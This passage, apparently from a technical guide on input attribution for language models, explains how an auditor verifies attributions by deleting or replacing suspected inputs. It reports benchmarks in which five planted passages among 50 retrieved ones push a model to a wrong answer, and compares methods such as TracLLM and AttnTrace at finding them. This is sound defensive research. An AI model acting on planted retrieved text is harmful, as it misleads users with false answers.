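Before acting on an attribution, the auditor should remove or replace the suspected input and measure how much the score that the attribution explained changes. For a whole reply, this means recomputing the log-probability of the original reply with the changed input, without generating a new reply.

In the treasurer example, the auditor could delete the false claim and compare the results with the table:

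- The log-probability of the original reply should fall by about 9.
- The contrast should fall by 1.5, from 1.0 to −0.5, so the model would now prefer to begin with "I".
- The projection should fall by 1.2, which is a move away from refusal.

The last two predictions need not conflict, because "I can't confirm why the treasurer left" is a natural answer when the newsletter gives no reason, and not necessarily a refusal on safety grounds. To check a norm, the auditor should measure the change in the whole prediction, for example with the KL divergence.

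These predictions are rough, since deleting text also shifts the attention that other tokens receive. Replacing "stole from the club" with "retired from the club" keeps the text natural, but it also adds evidence for a different answer. If a deletion and a replacement agree, they provide stronger evidence than either alone. The auditor should also make a similar change to a low-scoring passage to see how much any edit of that size affects the score.

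A developer can also generate new replies to test whether the assistant would still make the accusation, since it might do so in different words even after the original reply has become unlikely. Developers will usually want this test, but it cannot replace a check on the original score.

Removing one passage at a time can give badly misleading results when several passages make the same claim. Wang and colleagues, who developed TracLLM, planted five passages that supported a wrong answer to each question and gave the model 50 retrieved passages. The table shows what share of each method's top-ranked passages were planted. Random choice would give about 0.10.

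| Score for each passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradient norms | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Fall in the answer's probability without the passage | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| The answer's probability with only that passage | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Shapley values | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Each planted passage could generally produce the wrong answer by itself, so removing one left four others that could still produce it. Keeping only one passage worked much better, but that test fails when an answer depends on two passages together. If the newsletter repeated the accusation on several pages, the auditor should delete every copy at once and also test each copy alone.

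Repeated claims cause a similar problem for attention scores. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, found that competing passages divide the model's attention, which lowers the score of each. They therefore score many random subsets of the passages and average the results, using only the highest-scoring tokens in each passage. On HotpotQA, their method identified planted passages with a precision of 0.95 in about 10 seconds, compared with 0.80 in more than 100 seconds for TracLLM. This is a fast way to find candidates for removal, but it does not show whether a passage supported the answer, because attention weights have no sign.

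Checking that the scores add up to the right total cannot replace an intervention. In Nguyen's experiments, the size of the error in that total had a rank correlation of only −0.26 with performance in the deletion test, so a ranking can be useful even when its scores do not add up correctly.

In 60 of their benchmark failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked input tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. With AttnLRP this took an average of 1.7 tokens and succeeded every time, while a plain gradient method needed 3.7 tokens and succeeded in 96.7 per cent of cases. AttnLRP was therefore better at finding tokens that the error depended on. But any other prediction counted as a success, including another wrong one. An auditor should also check that the new reply is harmless and still answers the question.
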